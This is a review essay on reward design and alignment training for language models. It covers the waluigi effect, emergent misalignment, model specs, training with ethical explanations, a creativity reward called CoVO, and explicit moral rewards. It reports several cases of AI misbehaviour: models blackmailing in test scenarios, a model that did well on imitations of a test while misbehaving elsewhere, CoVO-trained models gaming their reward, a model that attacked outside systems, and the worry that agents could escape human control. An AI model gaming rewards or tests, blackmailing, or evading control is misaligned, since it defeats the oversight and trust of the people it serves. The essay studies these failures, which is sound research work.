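The survey's claim would hold only if training separated the two components so sharply that each hostile sentence had a much larger effect. If alignment reduced the bad component's weight from 1 in 10 to 1 in 1,000, the effect of each sentence, measured as a logarithm, would have to more than triple before the aligned model became easier to break. Wolf and colleagues report only "preliminary indications" that RLHF increases the separation and leave the question to later research. They also say that models without alignment training need "little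 effort" to be provoked into bad behavior, which counts against the survey's claim.

The waluigi effect comes from Nardo's *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* (2023), which defines it as the claim that training a model to have a desirable property makes the opposite property easier to bring out. One argument is that rules often appear in texts where somebody breaks them, so a rule can be a clue that a violation will follow. Another is that describing a character takes a lot of information, but describing its opposite then takes only a little more. Nardo also notes that stories tend to pair heroes with villains.

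Nardo also conjectures that chatbots drift toward the bad character and stay there. A deceitful character can act politely for a while, but a polite character would never be abusive, so one abusive reply rules out the polite character for good. The evidence is mostly conversations in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot turned hostile and did not become friendly again. These conversations are suggestive, but they come from one product and include no comparison with the same model before alignment training. A reply on LessWrong, *thoughts on the waluigi effect*, questions whether the effect applies to simple traits that, like their opposites, are already common in the training data.

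Betley and colleagues' work on emergent misalignment, published in *Nature* in January 2026, gives some support to the idea that a model's traits are connected. They trained models to write insecure code without warning the user, and the models then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. But because they trained the models toward bad behavior, their work doesn't show that training toward good behavior makes bad behavior easier to provoke.

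Kutasov's team have more direct evidence. Their model misbehaved much more often when the AI in a test scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits the idea that a model is a mixture of characters. But when they trained a model on stories about well-behaved AIs, it misbehaved less, whereas a strong waluigi effect would have made it misbehave more. These experiments tested how a model acts in a dilemma, not how it responds to jailbreaks, so they count against the survey's claim but don't refute it.

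### From ratings to reasons

By 2026, laboratories were publishing long descriptions of the behavior they wanted from their models. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from 29 October 2026, reorganizes the company's description around five values, under which a model should be faithful to what people intend, do as little harm as possible, be honest and open, respect people's agency, and show care. The document is meant to help models use good judgment in situations that their instructions don't cover. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both.

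OpenAI's new Model Spec directly addresses the problem of implicit goals. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI warns against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval", which is roughly what a crude form of RLHF rewards. The model also isn't supposed to decide privately what a person really wants. If a user is about to send an angry email, for example, the model can point out that they might regret it, but it should leave the decision to them.

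Such a document still has to affect training. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI acknowledges its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec and is testing new ways to teach the values. For evaluation, the company has a grader model check answers against the Spec. On its alignment blog, OpenAI reports that grading became more accurate when the grader also had a short note on what counts as compliance for each prompt, although in theory the Spec should be enough. Mowshowitz makes a related complaint that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on hard cases.

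Anthropic's experiments suggest that models learn more from examples with explanations than from examples alone. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI resisted a temptation much like those in their tests. This reduced the rate of misbehavior only from 22 to 15 percent. When the transcripts also showed the AI explaining its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 percent, and a larger set of about 85 million tokens reduced it to about 1 percent.

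The team then matched that result with only 3 million tokens of conversations in which the user, rather than the AI, faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave advice. Before training, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave and why. Without that step, the misbehavior rate was 19 percent. The model trained on advice also did better in a broader audit than the models trained on imitations of the test. That audit matters because training on a test can hide a problem without fixing it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such imitations, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

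In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about admirable AIs. Its blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In separate runs with a smaller model, the benefits of such documents lasted through later RL.

Most of these gains came from ordinary training on text. The survey focuses on RL and mentions such training only as preparation for the reward. But Kutasov and colleagues don't believe their methods would stop a model from learning to hack rewards in environments that encourage it, and they say developers still need to find ways to make rewards consistent with the constitution.

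## How have the authors designed rewards since?

In his 2025 thesis, Franceschelli keeps the survey's three purposes and nearly all its conclusions. He repeats its advice to add intrinsic rewards for exploration and its weakly supported claim that aligned models are easier to jailbreak. He still groups creativity with human values among the qualities that need a learned reward.

One exception, in a later chapter of the same thesis, is a formula that scores creativity from a language model's own probabilities. Around the same time, Musolesi and two other colleagues wrote moral rules directly into a reward.

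### A formula for creativity

Franceschelli and Musolesi (2025), in *Thinking Outside the (Gray) Box*, give a newer version of the formula, called CoVO (context-based value and originality). They developed it because language models tend to produce similar answers. Imitation already keeps a model close to its data, and they cite Kirk and colleagues (2024) for the finding that RLHF tends to reduce diversity further. This reduction is unsurprising, because RLHF can turn a 70 percent preference among raters into odds of thousands to one. Developers can recover some variety by sampling at a higher temperature, which flattens the model's probabilities, but the text may become less coherent.

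CoVO follows a standard definition of creativity, which requires a product to be both original and effective:

s = λ_v log p(z | x) − λ_o log p(x | z)

Here z is the request, x is the output, and p is the probability under a frozen copy of the original model. The first term is value, or how well the request can be inferred from the output. A sonnet about the sea has high value if someone who saw only the poem would guess the request was for a sonnet about the sea. The second term is originality, or how unlikely the original model was to write that output for the request. The weights λ_v and λ_o were both 1 in the experiments.

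To measure value, Franceschelli and Musolesi show the model the output, ask what instruction led to it, and check how much probability the model gives to the actual instruction. To measure originality, they compare each token with the model's most probable token at that point, so a text made entirely of most probable tokens scores zero. They average both measures over tokens to avoid favoring shorter texts, then add them to get the reward for GRPO.

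An invented example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the request is for a sad poem. A famous poem that the model has memorized might score −4 for value and 0 for originality, a total of −4. A good new poem might score −4 and 2, totaling −2, so it rightly ranks higher. But a string of random words might score −6 and 9, totaling 3, and rank above both. Its value score can fall only so far because the model can partly predict a common request even from text that reveals almost nothing about it. Its originality score, meanwhile, can be far higher than any readable poem's.

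Different numbers would not remove the problem. With exact probabilities and both weights at 1, Bayes' theorem gives:

log p(z | x) − log p(x | z) = log p(z) − log p(x)

For a given request, log p(z) is fixed, so the text that is least likely overall gets the highest score, even if it has nothing to do with the request. Franceschelli and Musolesi mention this interpretation of the score. Because of the averaging and the comparison with the most likely token, the reward they actually use doesn't match the equation exactly, which helps. When they left out the comparison, originality dominated, and the trained models tended to write more ungrammatical and repetitive poems.

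### Testing the creativity reward

The clearest gains came on NoveltyBench, a benchmark that asks a model for ten answers to each of 100 prompts. A classifier groups equivalent answers, and the number of groups is the novelty score. A learned reward model rates quality, with repeated answers earning nothing. Franceschelli and Musolesi trained two small models on a separate set of 1,000 prompts:

| Model | Novelty | Quality |
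|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4.31 | 3.90 |
| With CoVO | 8.71 | 3.89 |
| With CoVO and a KL penalty | 7.13 | 4.88 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 3.62 | 3.51 |
| With CoVO | 4.52 | 3.91 |
| With CoVO and a KL penalty | 4.31 | 3.85 |

Llama's novelty doubled, but its typical distinct answer must have become worse, because its quality score stayed flat. Repeated answers score nothing, so twice as many distinct answers should have raised the quality score if each had been as good as before. The KL penalty gave a better compromise, with most of the extra novelty and a clear rise in quality.

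Much of the new variety was in the form of the answers. The trained models used several templates instead of the original models' one or two, often to say similar things. Qwen's results also depended on how the researchers asked the model to guess the request. A reworded question raised its novelty to 6.03, a larger improvement than the original wording had produced over the untrained model.

Training on CoVO hardly changed accuracy in mathematics. A 7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 77.96 to 78.12 percent on GSM8K, a set of school problems, and fell from 33.55 to 33.29 percent on MATH, a harder set. Adding a reward for correct answers brought the scores to 78.33 and 33.76 percent, about five more problems than the original model solved on GSM8K and ten more on MATH. Each result comes from a single training run, so differences this small could easily be due to chance. CoVO alone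 has no obvious way to improve accuracy, because a wrong solution can reveal the question as clearly as a right one.

The poetry results were mixed. Before training, Llama-3-8B sometimes copied existing poems. Asked for a happy sonnet, it produced nearly all of Robert Louis Stevenson's "My Shadow", which got the lowest CoVO score of any of its poems. Franceschelli and Musolesi compared the poems with about 84,000 public-domain ones. For the kinds of poem used in training, the longest copied passage fell from 149 tokens to 8 without the KL penalty and to 16 with it. But the model also got worse at keeping to the line structure of requested forms such as the haiku. Its score for this fell from 0.36 to 0.08 without the penalty and to 0.30 with it. Qwen2.5-3B had copied very little before training, and afterwards its poems matched the requested tone less well.

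The untrained Llama's highest-scoring poem was a response to a request for a poignant tanka: "if your dreams / cannot comfort you, / why not try reality?" The poem is funny, but it has three lines instead of the five a tanka requires.

Some of the trained models hacked the reward. One Llama model, trained without the KL penalty, once wrote just "a poem" and received one of the highest possible scores, probably because those words make it easy to guess that the request was for a poem. In other cases the model filled its text with words associated with the requested tone. These tricks exploit the value term, whereas gibberish exploits the originality term. The KL penalty made them rare, although the few remaining repetitive poems still had the highest value scores.

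Franceschelli and Musolesi ran no human evaluation and left it to future work to test whether CoVO agrees with people's judgment. Training with CoVO doesn't require human ratings, but the evidence that it preserves quality on NoveltyBench still depends on a learned reward model. Computing CoVO also added about 50 percent to the training time in the mathematics experiment. According to the thesis, nobody knows how to calculate the value term for music or images. Franceschelli also tried using an earlier version of the score without further training, by showing a model several of its own answers in order of score and asking for a better one. Across 15 tasks related to creativity, this didn't consistently beat ordinary sampling.

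### Moral rules as rewards

The survey recommends learning from feedback because people's idea of what they want is mostly implicit. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) see this implicitness as a reason not to rely on feedback alone. When a reward model infers values from rankings, nobody states those values, so nobody can inspect them. A model may also appear to have good values because it mimics its users' morals, and its real values may become apparent only after deployment.

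Their alternative is an intrinsic reward, which comes from a rule built into the learner's training rather than from the task. They tested it in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose each round to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. A player gains one point by defecting, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated.

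Tennant and colleagues used PPO to train Gemma2-2b-it, a small open model from Google, to play the prisoner's dilemma. The prompt gave it the payoffs and the previous moves but called the choices "action1" and "action2" and didn't name the game, to keep the model from relying on what it had read about it. They trained it on four rewards. The first was the ordinary game score. The second was a deontological reward, based on ethics that judges actions by rules, which deducted a penalty ξ for defecting against someone who had cooperated in the previous round. The third was a utilitarian reward that added up both players' points, and the fourth combined the game score with the deontological penalty.

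If the opponent cooperated in the previous round, the rewards are:

| Model's move / opponent's move | Game | Deontological | Utilitarian | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate / cooperate | 3 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| Cooperate / defect | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Defect / cooperate | 4 | −ξ | 4 | 4 − ξ |
| Defect / defect | 1 | −ξ | 2 | 1 − ξ |

Under the utilitarian reward, cooperating always adds two points to the total, so the model should cooperate even with someone who always defects. The combined reward makes cooperation the better choice in a round only if ξ is more than 1. Under the deontological rule, any legal move earns 0 if the opponent defected in the previous round, so two players who defect forever never break the rule and score as well as two who always cooperate.

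Tennant and colleagues report that the models learned the intended moral strategies, both against a fixed opponent and against another model learning at the same time. Models that had first learned to play selfishly could unlearn this with a moral reward, and some strategies carried over to other games with payoff tables. The fixed opponent in the main experiments played tit-for-tat, copying the model's last move. A selfish player also does best in the long run by cooperating steadily with such an opponent, so cooperation there is weak evidence of a moral strategy, and the other games are a better test.

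The main limitation, which the researchers acknowledge, is that someone has to specify the reward for each environment, whereas RLHF can use feedback on anything people can describe in words. Few real moral decisions have agreed payoffs. During training, the researchers also prompted the model to choose the move that would earn the highest score, so a model trained on a moral reward may partly have been learning to disregard its instructions.

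In the survey's terms, this work moves part of alignment from the third purpose to objective maximization, where Goodhart's law is the known danger. A model could exploit the gap in the deontological rule, but anyone can find that gap by reading the definition, while a similar flaw in a reward model trained on hundreds of thousands of comparisons could go unnoticed for a long time. This seems to be the best argument for explicit rules, at least for the few prohibitions that people can state precisely. The same researchers still see a use for feedback, and *A Roadmap for Human-Agent Moral Alignment* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) sets out a plan to combine predefined intrinsic rewards with learned reward models.

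An and Du (2026), in *MoralReason*, doubt that the earlier experiments prove much about generalization, because the test games were so similar to the training game. They tried explicit moral rewards on written dilemmas, such as whether to help a dying parent end her life. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model received 3 points for choosing the action consistent with a given moral theory and lost 1 point for choosing the other. It could receive up to 2 more points for using the theory's vocabulary in its reasoning, but a wrong choice always scored lower than a right one.

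An and Du trained a separate model for each theory on 119 dilemmas and tested it on 50 others. Their alignment score measures how strongly a model prefers each of three theories relative to the others, and the three scores add up to 1. Training raised the utilitarian score from 0.207 to 0.964 and the deontological score from 0.207 to 0.657. Training on virtue ethics, which asks what an action shows about a person's character, did not improve that theory's score, which started at 0.586. They suggest that the model already leaned so far toward virtue ethics that further training had little effect.

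The first two results are encouraging for explicit rewards, but probably too favorable. An and Du reported the best score each model reached during training, and the deontological model had peaked halfway through and then declined. The new dilemmas also came from the same collection as the old ones. Because a moral theory doesn't come with a list of answers, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4 decide which action each theory favored. So for dilemmas more realistic than a game, the reward again depended on an AI's judgment.

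### Intrinsic motivation and human control

In *On the Creativity of AI Agents* (April 2026), Franceschelli and Musolesi asked how creative AI agents are and how much creativity people should want from them. They use the philosopher Margaret Boden's distinction between combining familiar ideas, exploring an established style, and transforming the style so that previously inconceivable ideas become possible. They argue that agents can combine and explore but can't approach transformational creativity, because an agent chooses its actions by sampling from a model of human language. They say this also limits an agent that builds its own tools, because the same model writes the tools.

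Franceschelli and Musolesi don't treat recent AI discoveries as exceptions. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 derived a new formula in theoretical physics by spotting a pattern in simpler expressions, but they consider this closer to extrapolating from known examples than to going beyond them. They would want to see something like a new non-Euclidean geometry or an unprecedented artistic style. They concede that testing for transformational creativity may be an unsolvable problem, which makes their claim difficult to refute or support.

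Their position has also hardened. A year earlier, Franceschelli had listed transformational creativity among the kinds that transformers, the networks behind modern language models, might achieve. But the 2026 argument applies only if fine-tuning hasn't pushed the model away from what it learned from people, and CoVO is an attempt to push it away.

Franceschelli and Musolesi also consider the creative process. They think agents lack intrinsic motivation, lasting learning from experience, and intentions of their own. They still favor the engineered motivation that the survey recommended, which could help an agent find several ways to solve a problem. An agent with authentic intrinsic motivation would take an interest in a task for its own sake, or change the task to make it more enjoyable. They warn that an enjoyable task could be useless or far from what people asked for, "potentially allowing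 agents to escape human control". They have a similar worry about agents that set their own goals and write their own reward functions.

The warning is reasonable, but the distinction between the two kinds of motivation offers less protection than it seems to. CoVO is an engineered reward, and a model trained on it still wrote the words "a poem" when asked for one. The model that Qi and colleagues trained on human-designed rewards in hackable environments went much further and attacked outside systems.
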